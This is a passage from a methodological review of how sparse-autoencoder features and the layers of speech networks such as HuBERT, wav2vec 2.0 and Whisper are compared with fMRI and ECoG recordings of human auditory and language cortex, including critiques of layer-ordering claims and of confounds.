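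In simulations, Liu and colleagues gave two systems 1,000 features each and varied the share they had in common, from 70% to 100%, and how tightly the second system compressed its features. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them, because the features were more compressed in the pair that shared them all. Ranking networks by brain score could therefore place a network with more of the brain's features below one with fewer. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two systems may be highly aligned overall even if they agree on only some features.

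If superposition hides agreement, undoing it should restore the agreement. Liu and colleagues tested this first on artificial data with 1,024 known features. Above the compressed-sensing threshold, SAEs trained with the true features as targets recovered them almost perfectly, and the recovered features predicted the other system almost perfectly. SAEs that received only the neurons' activity, as any SAE on a real network must, did nearly as well above that threshold. However, the researchers set these SAEs' dictionary size and number of active features to the true values, which nobody knows for Whisper.

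The researchers then compared 630 pairs of layers in two families of image networks, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, one network's SAE features predicted the other network's activity better than its raw activation vectors did. But the two SAEs in each pair had been trained jointly, with a loss that rewarded each one for helping to rebuild the other network's activity. This training alone could explain why the features predicted better.

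Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) made the comparison with human brains in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They used fMRI recordings of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times, and predicted voxels in the higher areas of the ventral stream, the part of the visual system most involved in recognising objects. They trained the SAEs only on the image networks' activations. When they replaced a layer's activation vectors with SAE features, ridge regression predicted the voxels 13.9% better for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 3.5% better for a vision transformer. These figures are for one person, and the other three showed a similar pattern.

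A gain like this is more interesting than equal prediction because it does not follow from the readout derivation. An SAE's encoder sets most features to zero, which is a nonlinear step, so a linear regression on the features can make predictions that no linear regression on the activation vectors could. Longon and colleagues interpret the gain as agreement that was previously hidden, but acknowledge that the SAE might be building new representations instead of untangling old ones. The gain might also come from the number of features, since even random features predict the brain better as their number grows. An increase of 3.5% therefore needs to be compared with the result from an untrained SAE of the same size and sparsity, the kind of control that Longon and colleagues used in their experiments on small artificial networks.

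Their other results show that SAEs can also lower a score. When two copies of ResNet50 were trained from different starting points, their SAE features at a middle layer matched one-to-one less well than their neurons did. At a deeper layer, the features matched better. Regression from one network's SAE features to the other's usually did worse than regression between the raw neurons, probably because the two SAEs' reconstruction errors add up. Even where features raise a regression score, the score measures the whole dictionary. Ridge regression spreads its weights over thousands of features, so the score cannot show which of them the brain shares.

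### Measures that depend on the axes

To test feature directions, a researcher needs a score that changes when the directions change. The simplest method pairs each voxel or electrode with the single feature that correlates with it best in the training data, then computes each pair's correlation on new data. In the consonant code, an electrode that responds only to frication has a correlation of 1 with the frication axis, but after the 45-degree rotation its best correlation with either axis is 0.71. Longon and colleagues give the general rule for uncorrelated features. If one system has a unit for a single feature and the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the best match has a correlation of 1/√n.

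One-to-one matching can distinguish between the two dictionaries that ridge regression could fit equally well. Suppose there are four sounds, /s/, /f/, "sh" and a vowel, and an electrode responds to all three fricatives. The first dictionary's fricative feature is active on the same three sounds, so its correlation with the electrode is 1. In the second dictionary, that feature is inactive on /s/, and the best correlation is 0.58. For an electrode that responds only to /f/ and "sh", the second dictionary reaches 1 and the first reaches 0.58. One-to-one matching therefore shows which dictionary more closely resembles the responses at the recording site. It can favour the network's true units only to the extent that the cortex divides up sounds in the same way as the network.

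Soft matching relaxes the pairing by letting each feature and voxel divide a fixed total weight among several partners. The score is the highest average correlation that any such division allows. Because all the weight must be assigned, features with no counterpart at the recorded sites lower the score. With a dictionary of 6,144 features and an electrode grid that covers part of one temporal lobe, most features could lack a counterpart. Sparse regression keeps the encoding model but penalises the sum of the absolute weights, |b_1| + |b_2| + …, instead of the sum of their squares. For the frication electrode, this sum is 0.5 on the original axes and 0.71 on the rotated ones, so the penalty favours the original axes.

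Measures of axis alignment would be of little use if axes were arbitrary in both systems. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes privileged if something about the network makes features more likely to line up with them, but stresses that features often still don't. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such axes in several brain systems and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. Measures of axis alignment also distinguished models that standard measures scored alike.

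de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models, with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. They matched each voxel to its best artificial neuron, then rotated the model's activation vectors at random and matched them again. In one experiment the mean correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054, and in another from 0.071 to 0.052. All 12 models showed a drop in both experiments. The effect is consistent but small, and even on the original axes a single artificial neuron explains less than 1% of a voxel's variance. When the researchers searched for the best rotation, it beat the original axes for every model. They call the axes "partially canonical". In sensory cortex and convolutional networks, they report, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

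It is still unclear why brains and networks should share any axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that a hard task can produce shared axes because it has few good solutions. De Varda and colleagues explain that this argument applies where a network puts each neuron's activity through its own nonlinear step, but the vector they studied, which passes from one transformer layer to the next, has no such step. They suspect that the shared axes arise partly because the training algorithm adjusts each weight at its own rate. Untrained models showed hardly any preference for their own axes, and the preference grew during training.

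This evidence concerns the axes that a network already has. It gives some support to Cammarata's view that individual artificial neurons are meaningful, though his view was about neurons inside the layers. The SAE learns the direction of each dictionary feature, so these features need a separate test of whether they match voxels better than both random directions and artificial neurons do.

Voxels and electrodes limit how much any of these measures can show because both average over many neurons. Voxel boundaries also depend on how the person lay in the scanner. Moving the grid by half a voxel would give different mixtures of neurons and so, strictly speaking, different axes. Voxels can have consistent tuning only if neighbouring neurons tend to respond to the same things. Single-neuron recordings by Leonard and colleagues suggest that this is only partly true in the superior temporal gyrus.

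By the 1/√n rule, if an electrode sums four kinds of tuning in equal parts, a network feature that perfectly matches one of them would correlate with the electrode at only 0.5. With ten kinds, the correlation would be 0.32, and noise would lower it further. A badly chosen direction that mixes the same ten could score higher than a real feature, because the axis that best fits a mixed recording is itself a mixture.

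Recordings of single neurons avoid this problem but cover very few sites. The alternative is to separate the mixtures in the brain data too. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) asked why networks trained on one task predict the whole visual system surprisingly well, although its pathways do different jobs. They broke the fMRI responses in each pathway into sparse components and built a measure of alignment sensitive to the axes of tuning. By this measure, standard image networks resembled the ventral stream more than the other two pathways, and the differences were clearer than with measures of overall geometry. But the components depend on a sparsity assumption much like an SAE's. If both sides of a comparison go through similar algorithms, some of the agreement may come from the algorithms.

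## Do the layers of speech networks match the stages of auditory cortex?

A dictionary feature's brain score can come from the layer the feature was taken from, so we need to know how well whole layers match the brain before anyone trains an SAE on them. The claim that successive layers match successive stages of the auditory system rests mainly on four studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022, *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*) and Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022, *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*) used fMRI and self-supervised networks, which learn from audio without transcripts. Li and colleagues used ECoG, and Tuckute and colleagues compared the widest range of networks. All four teams fitted encoding models to one layer at a time and looked for the layer that best predicted each part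 of the brain.

| Study | Listeners | Sounds | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | 6, fMRI | 27 radio stories, over five hours | HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, two older self-supervised networks, DeepSpeech2 |
| Millet and colleagues | 412, fMRI | about an hour of audiobooks per person, in English, French or Mandarin | wav2vec 2.0, with several kinds of training |
| Li and colleagues | 9 patients, ECoG | 499 short English sentences | HuBERT and four others |
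| Tuckute and colleagues | groups of 8 and 20, fMRI | 165 natural sounds of two seconds each | 19 networks |

Wav2vec 2.0 has the same layout as HuBERT base but a different training task. It is trained to distinguish the true content of a masked stretch of sound from false candidates.

### The fMRI maps

In the recordings that Vaidya and colleagues used, HuBERT's ninth transformer layer gave the best predictions on average, both over the whole cortex and over the auditory cortex alone, so these averages show no ordering. The ordering appears only when voxels are compared with each other. For each listener, the researchers made a table of how well every layer predicted every voxel, subtracted the row and column averages, and used principal components analysis to find the main pattern in what remained. A contrast between the lower and the upper-middle layers accounted for 57% of the variation,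 and every other pattern accounted for less than 10%. The lower layers did relatively better in primary auditory cortex, and the upper-middle layers did relatively better in the angular gyrus and the precuneus, two areas involved in processing meaning.

Because the averages are subtracted, a voxel can have "leaned" toward a layer that does not predict it best. Suppose layers 1 and 9 predict a voxel in primary auditory cortex with correlations of 0.20 and 0.22, and a voxel in the angular gyrus with correlations of 0.10 and 0.20 (the numbers are invented). After the subtraction, the auditory voxel has +0.02 for layer 1 and −0.02 for layer 9, and the other voxel has the reverse. The auditory voxel therefore appears to lean toward layer 1, although layer 9 predicts both voxels better. Vaidya and colleagues describe the lower layers as comparable to the upper-middle layers only in primary auditory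 cortex, and do not claim that the lower layers predict it better.

Millet and colleagues trained their own copies of wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of speech, roughly what an infant might hear while learning a language. For every voxel in every listener, they found which of the network's 19 layers (seven convolution layers, then twelve transformer layers) best predicted its activity, and they averaged the results over the 412 people. The first transformer layers, which come after the seven convolution layers, best predicted Heschl's gyrus. Deeper layers best predicted the inferior frontal gyrus and the superior temporal sulcus, the groove below the superior temporal gyrus. The gradient continued into areas that control movement. The convolution layers predicted brain activity less well than the transformer layers.

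These maps are clear and come from a very large group, but averaging hides a lot of detail. The formula places the layers on a circle, with the first and last close together. If the second layer fit best for half the listeners and the eighteenth for the other half, the average would fall at the edge of the range rather than near the tenth layer. The network also predicted some areas much better than others. It reached 19% of the noise ceiling on average over the whole cortex, and up to 74% in and around Heschl's gyrus, where it did best. The evidence for the deep end of the ordering therefore comes from areas where the network explains less of the response.

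### Simulated nerves and recorded cortex

Li and colleagues wanted to follow speech all the way from the ear. Their score divides the R² of a network layer by the R² of a hand-made list of 208 acoustic, phonetic and pitch features, so a score of 1 means that the layer does no better than the list. For HuBERT, the best layers were:

| Stage | Responses from | Best transformer layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
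| Auditory nerve | 50 simulated neurons | 1 | 1.40 |
| Midbrain | 100 simulated neurons | 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | 53 electrodes | 1 | 1.03 |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 144 electrodes | 10 | 1.23 |

From top to bottom, the table seems to show the network's layers following the order of the auditory pathway, but the order of the first two stages is an assumption, not a finding about the listeners. The responses in those two rows come from a computer model of the ear and midbrain, in which the simulated midbrain takes the simulated nerve's output as its input. The comparison is still informative because the model has done well against recordings from single cells.

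In Heschl's gyrus, every transformer layer predicted activity about equally well, and the first layer's 3% advantage over the hand-made list was not statistically significant. Across the five networks, performance there ranged from 3.5% below the list to 11.4% above it. Li and colleagues conclude that speech networks do not model Heschl's gyrus well, and they connect this with evidence that the superior temporal gyrus has its own input from the thalamus. The ordering in the recorded data therefore consists of a single contrast between a flat curve in Heschl's gyrus and a peak at the tenth layer in the superior temporal gyrus.

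That peak is broad. Li and colleagues divided the 144 electrodes into two groups by how they responded to a sentence. The 83 electrodes with sustained responses had their best score, 1.26, at layer 10, but layers 6 to 12 did not differ significantly. The other 61 responded mainly at the start of a sentence. Their best score was 1.20 at layer 5, significantly better than only the first transformer layer's score. The two groups' nominal best layers were therefore five apart, even though the electrodes were in the same gyrus. Li and colleagues suggest that HuBERT carries information about sentence onsets through all its layers, which would explain why so many layers predict the second group's responses.

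### Nineteen networks, two measures

An earlier study by Kell and colleagues had found that the stages of one kind of network, trained to recognise words and musical genres, corresponded to regions of auditory cortex. To test how general this was, Tuckute and colleagues collected nine public networks, built for tasks such as transcription, captioning and separating speakers, and trained ten of their own. They compared these networks with a standard set of hand-designed filters that respond to patterns of frequency and timing. All ten of their own networks predicted the auditory cortex better than the filters, but only five of the nine public ones did, and some were far worse. Evidently, training a network on a lot of audio and getting it to do a task well does not guarantee that it will match the brain.

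For the fifteen networks that beat the filters, the researchers compared the stage that best predicted primary auditory cortex with the stage that best predicted each of three surrounding regions. The best stage was later for the surrounding regions in nearly every network, and this held for all three regions in both groups of listeners (p < 0.005 in each of the six comparisons). But the three surrounding regions did not differ reliably from one another, so the order has only two steps. It also spans only part of the network, since middle stages best predicted primary auditory cortex, later stages best predicted the surrounding regions, and the deepest stages were almost never the best for any voxel.

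RSA gave the same two steps. But when Tuckute and colleagues compared the network stage that each method assigned to each region, one method's assignments explained only 21% of the variance in the other's. Noise cannot explain this, because each method gave nearly the same assignments in the two groups of listeners (R² of 0.87 for regression and 0.94 for RSA). Changing the measure therefore preserves the direction of the ordering but often changes the layer assigned to a given region.

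The fifteen networks also provide fewer than fifteen independent tests. Ten of them use one of two architectures, and most of those ten were trained on the same recordings. The two groups of listeners were different people, but they heard the same 165 sounds.

### How much training contributes

Some ordering might come from the architecture alone, since deeper layers can combine sound over longer stretches even without training. Tuckute and colleagues tested this by shuffling the learned weights within each stage of every network, which keeps the architecture and the overall distribution of the weights but destroys their learned arrangement. Every shuffled network predicted brain responses worse than the original, and none beat the filters. Their best-predicting stages did not differ significantly between primary auditory cortex and the regions around it. The shuffled networks could still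 predict the part of the brain's response that follows sound frequency fairly well, probably because the network's input already separates frequencies.

An untrained network did much better in the study by Millet and colleagues. In the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus, a wav2vec 2.0 with random weights reached 67% of the score of a copy trained on the listener's own language, and a copy trained on sounds without speech reached 87%. These scores are correlations, so the untrained network explained about 45% as much variance as the copy trained on the native language, which is still a lot for a network that has learned nothing. The average gains from training over the cortex were small. Training on non-speech sounds raised the correlation by 0.006, a foreign language added another 0.002, and the native language added 0.002 more. With 412 listeners, all three gains were statistically significant.

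Shuffling removed the order of the best stages, which is good evidence that training creates that order. But the results from the untrained wav2vec 2.0 show that a high score in speech areas is much weaker evidence of what training contributes. Anyone who reports that a layer, or a dictionary made from it, predicts the superior temporal gyrus "well" therefore needs to report the untrained network's score too.

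Li and colleagues compared attention in a trained HuBERT and one with random weights. In the trained network, deeper layers drew more on the preceding phonemes and syllables, while the random network showed no such trend. The layers that drew more on this context also better predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus, though not in the earlier stages. This correlation is based on only twelve layers, and both quantities tend to increase with depth. Anything else that increases with depth would also correlate with how well a layer predicts that activity, so the result does not show that attention is the cause.

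The best evidence that training matters comes from comparing networks trained on different languages. Li and colleagues trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin, and played both languages to English speakers and to three Mandarin speakers. The English network predicted English speakers' responses better when they heard English than when they heard Mandarin, and the gap in the score grew from 0.16 at the end of the convolution layers to 0.31 at the tenth transformer layer. The Mandarin network predicted Mandarin speakers' responses better when they heard Mandarin, and the gap grew from 0.29 to 0.41. A simple model based on the spectrogram predicted responses to both languages about equally well, so recording quality alone does not explain the gap. But these comparisons pair each network with listeners who share its language, so part of the gap could arise because the network handles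 foreign speech badly, regardless of how the listeners' brains process it.

Recent work supports the same conclusion. *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages* (Fadelli, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for which Keshishian, Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from the auditory cortex of 15 epilepsy patients during 30 minutes of stories. They compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained to recognise speech. These networks process sound in order without using later input, which avoids a weakness of comparisons with HuBERT run on whole sentences. Deeper layers matched areas further from the primary auditory cortex, but only in networks trained on speech in a specific language. Mesgarani told Fadelli that the brain and the networks follow "a nearly identical sequence" from acoustic features to meaning. This description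 is stronger than the flat curves in the earlier ECoG study would suggest.

*Bridging Acoustics and Semantics* reports a related effect in native Chinese speakers, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. A version of Whisper fine-tuned on Chinese matched the listeners' brain activity better than the multilingual versions did. Larger versions also matched it better than smaller ones, so comparisons between networks need to hold size constant.

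### From sound to words in conversation

Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space*, recorded four epilepsy patients around the clock as they talked with family, friends and hospital staff. These conversations are a broader sample of speech than sentences read aloud in a laboratory. The recordings include about 100 hours of conversation, half listening and half speaking, with 644 usable electrodes in the left hemisphere.

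For each word, Goldstein and colleagues took what they call an acoustic embedding from the input to Whisper's encoder, a speech embedding from the encoder's top layer and a language embedding from the decoder. They reduced each embedding to 50 numbers and used it to predict the ECoG signal at times from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it. While patients listened, the acoustic embeddings gave significant predictions at 46 electrodes, the speech embeddings at 186 and the language embeddings at 135. The speech embeddings did better in the superior temporal gyrus and in areas that control the mouth and face, while the language embeddings did better in the inferior frontal and angular gyri. The timing fit this division. Predictions from the speech embeddings peaked in the superior temporal gyrus an average of 54 milliseconds after a word began, and those from the language embeddings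 peaked in the inferior frontal gyrus at 247 milliseconds.

The results held on conversations that the regression had not seen, with correlations of up to 0.5, which is impressive for such uncontrolled recordings. But the study compares only three points in the network, the two ends of the encoder and the decoder, so it does not test the order of the layers in between. Adding the acoustic vectors to the speech vectors improved predictions at only a few electrodes, so the order again has only two clear steps.

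The encoder and decoder also differ in input as well as depth. In one version of the analysis, Goldstein and colleagues cut the connection between them and gave the decoder only the written transcript. The decoder's vectors then gave results similar to those from GPT-2, a language model that processes only text. The contrast between the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri could therefore reflect the difference between sound and text as much as the difference between earlier and later layers. When the decoder also received the audio, its vectors predicted brain activity better, including in the inferior frontal gyrus. Many electrodes responded to both speech and language information, and Goldstein and colleagues argue against assigning the two to separate areas.

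A smaller fMRI study, *Condition-Dependent Representational Alignment between Whisper and the Human Speech Network*, supports the same conclusion about the end of the sequence. In it, 25 people listened to clean and noisy sentences, and the researchers fitted encoding models to each layer of Whisper's smallest version. With clean speech, the closest match was between the decoder and the left middle frontal gyrus, well outside the auditory cortex.

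### When the best layers coincide

A network can predict brain responses without its layers following the order of cortical stages if the same depth predicts best everywhere. Ciferri and colleagues found that Whisper's intermediate layers consistently gave the best predictions of ECoG responses to words. They present this as a correspondence between the network's hierarchy and the cortex. The result shows that depth matters, but a matching order would require the best layer to change from one area to the next. Their nonlinear mapping also makes the best layer harder to interpret.

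The clearest challenge to this match comes from *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, in which Moussa and Toneva tested how well each layer of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 predicted fMRI recordings of eight people. Without brain-tuning, the same layer best predicted both the primary auditory regions and the language regions. However, the early layers predicted the primary regions almost as well as the best layer did, while both the early and the final layers were much worse than the best layer at predicting the language regions. This agrees with Vaidya and colleagues' findings, because their map shows relative preferences. The two studies are probably not independent, since both used 27 stories from the same radio programme.

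Moussa and Toneva then fine-tuned the networks on brain data. They trained a separate copy for each listener to predict that person's fMRI responses to 25 stories, and kept two other stories for testing. This brain-tuning gave the networks the ordering that many people assume they have without it. The late layers were now the best match for the language regions, while the upper-middle and late layers became somewhat worse at predicting the primary auditory regions. In tests on separate recordings, the late layers also became the best at identifying phonemes.

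Part of this result follows from the method. The training signal enters at the network's output, and many of the target voxels were in the language regions, so one would expect the last layers to get better at predicting those regions. It is less obvious why they should get worse at predicting the primary regions, because the targets also included auditory cortex. A brain-tuned network cannot provide independent evidence for its own features, because the researchers fitted it to the brain. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that MEG recordings matched the layers of a speech recogniser in a "quasi-hierarchical" way, and that reorganising the layers to follow the brain patterns made the recogniser better at recognising words. This improvement makes brain data useful for engineering, but it is not evidence that the original layers had the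 brain's order.

Studies also disagree about which networks match best. Li and colleagues found that self-supervised networks predicted the auditory pathway at least as well as networks trained on transcripts, and Millet and colleagues found a small advantage for self-supervision (0.002 in correlation). *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* reached a different ranking by simulating fMRI experiments on the networks and checking whether they reproduced response patterns typical of the human auditory cortex. Networks trained on units smaller than words, such as phonemes, reproduced the patterns better than self-supervised networks and networks trained on whole words. This does not contradict the regression results, because predicting a response and reproducing a characteristic pattern are different tests. But it does mean that HuBERT's high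 regression scores are a poor reason to assume that the network processes speech as the cortex does.

### How firm is the order?

The studies agree most that deeper layers gain an advantage over shallow ones with distance from the primary auditory cortex. The evidence that early layers best match early auditory areas is much weaker. In the ECoG data, all of HuBERT's layers match primary auditory cortex nearly equally well, and in the fMRI data, the early layers match it about as well as the middle ones. This is easy to explain in a transformer, because acoustic information can survive to a late layer. A good match with Heschl's gyrus is therefore weak evidence of where in the network a feature belongs.

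The order is also coarse. Layers 6 to 12 were statistically indistinguishable for the sustained sites in the superior temporal gyrus, so those electrodes provide almost no evidence for the real order of these seven layers over the other 5,039 possible orders. The 19-network comparison found only two steps in the cortex. A network whose layers had no relation to the brain would match the order of two steps half the time by chance, so a correct order in one network has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. Agreement across many networks is stronger evidence, but for a general tendency of trained networks rather than the position of any particular layer.

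Existing brain recordings can therefore only help test claims about dictionary features that are far apart in depth. They might provide some support for the claim that fricative features appear at layer 2 of HuBERT and word features at layer 10, if the word features predicted responses beyond the primary auditory cortex that the fricative features could not. They cannot help show that one feature appears at layer 7 and another at layer 9, because they do not distinguish those two layers even when each is compared as a whole.

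The least settled point is whether the order holds in individual listeners. Vaidya and colleagues show their map of layer preferences for one participant. Millet and colleagues warn that pooling 412 people could mask a more modular organisation in each person. Tuckute and colleagues averaged the best stages over listeners and then tested the order across networks, so their significance values measure how consistent the order is across networks, not across people. Li and colleagues report largely consistent results across their patients, but they ran their main tests across electrodes, so patients with more electrodes count for more. Only four of the nine patients had a grid on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, where Heschl's gyrus lies. At most four people could therefore have shown both the flat curve there and the peak at layer 10 in the superior temporal gyrus. Before testing a dictionary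 on a single patient's recordings, a researcher should check whether whole layers show any order in that patient.

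## Other explanations for the match

Speech networks predict brain responses to new stretches of speech, and their deeper layers do relatively better away from the primary auditory cortex. This may be because networks and brains share features, but a layer could also predict an electrode's signal for other reasons. The layer and the signal may both follow obvious properties of the sound, the layer's activity may vary in so many ways that some of them fit the signal, or the test may be too easy.

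### Known properties of speech

Any network that processes speech must carry information about its loudness and sounds, and the auditory cortex responds to both. Shimizu and colleagues measured how much of the match such properties account for. They described the podcast in their study with six sets of features: a spectrogram of the last half-second, a bank of filters for patterns of frequency and timing, the probability that someone is speaking, the phonemes, the grammatical role of each word, and its meaning. For meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it expresses personal values or beliefs, with three different amounts of context. The six sets contain fewer than 1,500 numbers in total for each moment.

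The researchers then used variance partitioning on large versions of HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. The six sets accounted for over 95% of the brain response that the networks explained in the earliest layers, and still over 75% in the latest layers.

They also turned the question round and asked how much of the response explained by one feature set the network explained too. For the spectrogram this share was highest in early layers, and for phonemes in middle to late ones:

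| Network | Spectrogram, highest share | Spectrogram, lowest share in later layers | Phonemes, highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.90 (layer 0) | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| WavLM | 0.80 (layer 0) | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Whisper | 0.79 (layer 5) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The shares for grammar and meaning rose more slowly than the share for phonemes and peaked in deeper layers. Deeper layers therefore gain some of the information that the brain responds to and lose some. Adding the six sets to the regression improved the predictions at every layer of all three networks, so no single layer contains all the information reflected in the electrode recordings.

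Part of this trade-off concerns time. The variance that Whisper shared with a spectrogram of the last 50 milliseconds fell with layer depth in every region that Shimizu and colleagues examined. With a spectrogram of the last half-second, the shared variance fell in Heschl's gyrus but rose in the superior temporal gyrus until about layer 16 of 32. Whisper's deeper layers describe longer stretches of sound less precisely, and the superior temporal gyrus integrates sound over longer stretches than Heschl's gyrus does. This similarity could produce some of the layer-to-region correspondence without any shared phonetic features. The explanation fits HuBERT less well, because HuBERT's vectors already cover a longer stretch at layer 0 and only lose acoustic detail after that.

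The result supports the claim that deep layers contain phonetic information that the cortex responds to, and it identifies that information. Two of the six sets describe grammar and meaning, so loudness alone doesn't explain the match. But the result weakens the case for using the match to validate a dictionary feature. If a feature follows /s/ and predicts an electrode, a list of phonemes from a transcript should predict that electrode too, without any dictionary.

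The six sets also leave part of the match unexplained, and this part was larger in deeper layers and larger networks. For Whisper's last layer, it was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Shimizu and colleagues think it probably reflects complex, high-level features that their sets miss. That is plausible, but it could reflect anything the sets omit. For example, there is no separate set for the speaker's identity or intonation. A larger network also gives the regression more numbers to work with, which could increase the unexplained part.

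### Subtracting features from the network

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), Oota, Çelik and colleagues removed known properties from the network's activity before fitting the encoding model. They used ridge regression to predict the activation vectors from one set of features, such as phonemes, and kept only what the regression failed to predict. If the match with a brain area then disappears, the match depended on those features or on something correlated with them. The fMRI recordings came from six people who both listened to and read the same radio stories.

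In areas that process words and meaning, the match with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper fell to chance after features were removed. Removing a set of 108 phonological features had the largest effect, eliminating 80% to 100% of wav2vec 2.0's match there. Three text models, BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5, kept most of their match with the same areas. In the early auditory cortex, the speech networks kept a significant part of their match, while the text models lost nearly all of theirs.

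The text models show how a simple property can produce a high score. They never receive sound, yet they predicted activity in the early auditory cortex very well while people listened. The most influential property in these models was the number of letters, which correlates with the number of phonemes. Speech networks also predicted activity in the early visual cortex while people read. Oota and colleagues conclude that simple properties explain this entirely, although their results show that a considerable part remains unexplained.

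They also conclude that earlier fMRI matches, including those found by Vaidya and colleagues and by Millet and colleagues, were largely due to low-level information. This seriously challenges the deep end of the layer ordering, which depends on areas beyond the auditory cortex. But "low-level" here covers phonemes and the movements that produce them, which Shimizu and colleagues group with the higher-order features. A match that depends on phonemes can still reflect a good deal of processing.

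The subtraction can also remove too much. One of the sets records which of 858 possible pairs of neighbouring phonemes occur, and a pair is often enough to identify a short word. When Oota and colleagues removed this set from BERT, the match with language areas fell by 20% to 40%, although BERT has no access to phonemes. They suspect that this also removed information about short words. In the early auditory cortex, the subtraction can remove too little. Their formula removes one set at a time, so the activity left after subtracting the phonemes can still contain the spectrogram. Shimizu and colleagues fitted all their sets together, which may be why they found so little left over in early layers.

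The two teams disagree about whether speech networks capture meaning. Shimizu and colleagues first isolated the part of the brain's response that only their meaning features explained, beyond sound, phonemes and grammar. In the inferior frontal gyrus, the speech networks accounted for about 40% of that part. The figure rose with the size of the network and with the length of the audio, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and up to 30 seconds for Whisper. Oota and colleagues tried windows of up to 64 seconds and still found no sign of meaning, so context alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They also used much smaller networks, and fMRI measurements two seconds apart. Large speech networks probably carry some of the meaning that the brain responds to, while small ones carry little that fMRI can detect.

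*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* gives context a larger role. Its ECoG recordings come from 16 people who heard 599 sentences. The predictions of wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2 shared nearly half their variance in the auditory cortex. To isolate context, the researchers took a middle layer of GPT-2 and subtracted what its first layer could predict. The information that both networks shared with this remainder predicted brain responses better than the information they shared with the spectrogram or with fixed word meanings. However, the remainder can also encode a word's position in the sentence, and brain responses change over the course of a sentence for several reasons.

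*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes three speech networks that captured meaning better after researchers trained them on fMRI recordings. This suggests that the training supplied something useful that the original networks lacked, which fits both the partial result and the negative one.

### How a layer spreads its variance

A regression can only use the ways in which a layer's activity varies from sound to sound. A layer whose activity varies in many ways gives the regression more patterns to combine, so the layer may predict brain responses well without any special resemblance to the brain.

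The theory of Canatar and colleagues makes this precise. It sorts a layer's activity into patterns across sounds, from strongest to weakest, and splits the regression's error into one term per pattern:

error = a_1 e_1 + a_2 e_2 + …

e_i = C κ² / (N s_i + κ)²

Here a_i is the share of the brain response that follows pattern i, s_i is the strength of that pattern in the layer, and N is the number of training sounds. The constants κ and C depend on the ridge penalty and all the pattern strengths. If N is much larger than the number of patterns, κ is close to the penalty and C is close to 1.

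Spreading a layer's variance over more patterns helps only when the brain response is spread out too. In an invented example with κ = 1 and C = 1, layer A has two patterns with N s_i = 9. Layer B has the same two patterns and 16 others, all 18 with N s_i = 1, so the total strength is the same. A leaves 1/(9 + 1)² = 1% of the response that follows each of its patterns unexplained, and B leaves 1/(1 + 1)² = 25%. A leaves 100% of any response that follows the other 16 patterns unexplained. If the brain response is spread evenly over all 18 patterns, A's total error is 89% and B's is 25%. If the response follows only the two patterns in A, the errors are 1% and 25%.

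In recordings from the visual cortex, Canatar and colleagues found that the number of dimensions over which a layer spreads its variance was a poor predictor of its error. They also combined the pattern strengths of a trained image network with the brain shares of an untrained one, and the reverse. For a late visual area, the trained network's shares gave low error with either set of strengths, so training helped there by producing patterns that lined up better with the brain. But in the primary visual cortex the strengths did matter, and those of early layers gave lower error than those of late layers.

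In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested a related idea on speech. They estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activation vectors vary, even when those vectors lie on a curved surface. A spiral in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number gives the position along it. They used 10,000 audiobook clips so that the estimate would describe the layer in general rather than its response to the sounds in the brain experiments.

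In Whisper, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also predicted the brain better, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. The correlations for the large version of WavLM were 0.90 and 0.42. The smaller WavLM showed no significant relationship (−0.14 and 0.21), and the researchers attribute its brain scores to low-level similarity with the auditory cortex. The relationship therefore held in only two of the three speech networks. It was more consistent in the six language models they tested.

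High intrinsic dimension alone did not produce as strong a match with the brain. Random features built with increasing intrinsic dimension reached a correlation of only about 0.04 with fMRI responses, while the best network layers exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers conclude that a high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. As further evidence, they fine-tuned the smaller WavLM on fMRI data, which raised its brain score, semantic content and intrinsic dimension together. But fine-tuning changes many things at once, so this doesn't establish which of the three caused the others, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't have a full causal explanation.

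Two studies of text models are also relevant to the geometric explanation. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after dimensionality reduction, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain them. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) notes that the link between dimension and brain score varies with architecture, size and stage of training. Geometry probably affects which layer scores best, but it does not explain why trained networks do so much better than random features.

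### Easy tests and missing baselines

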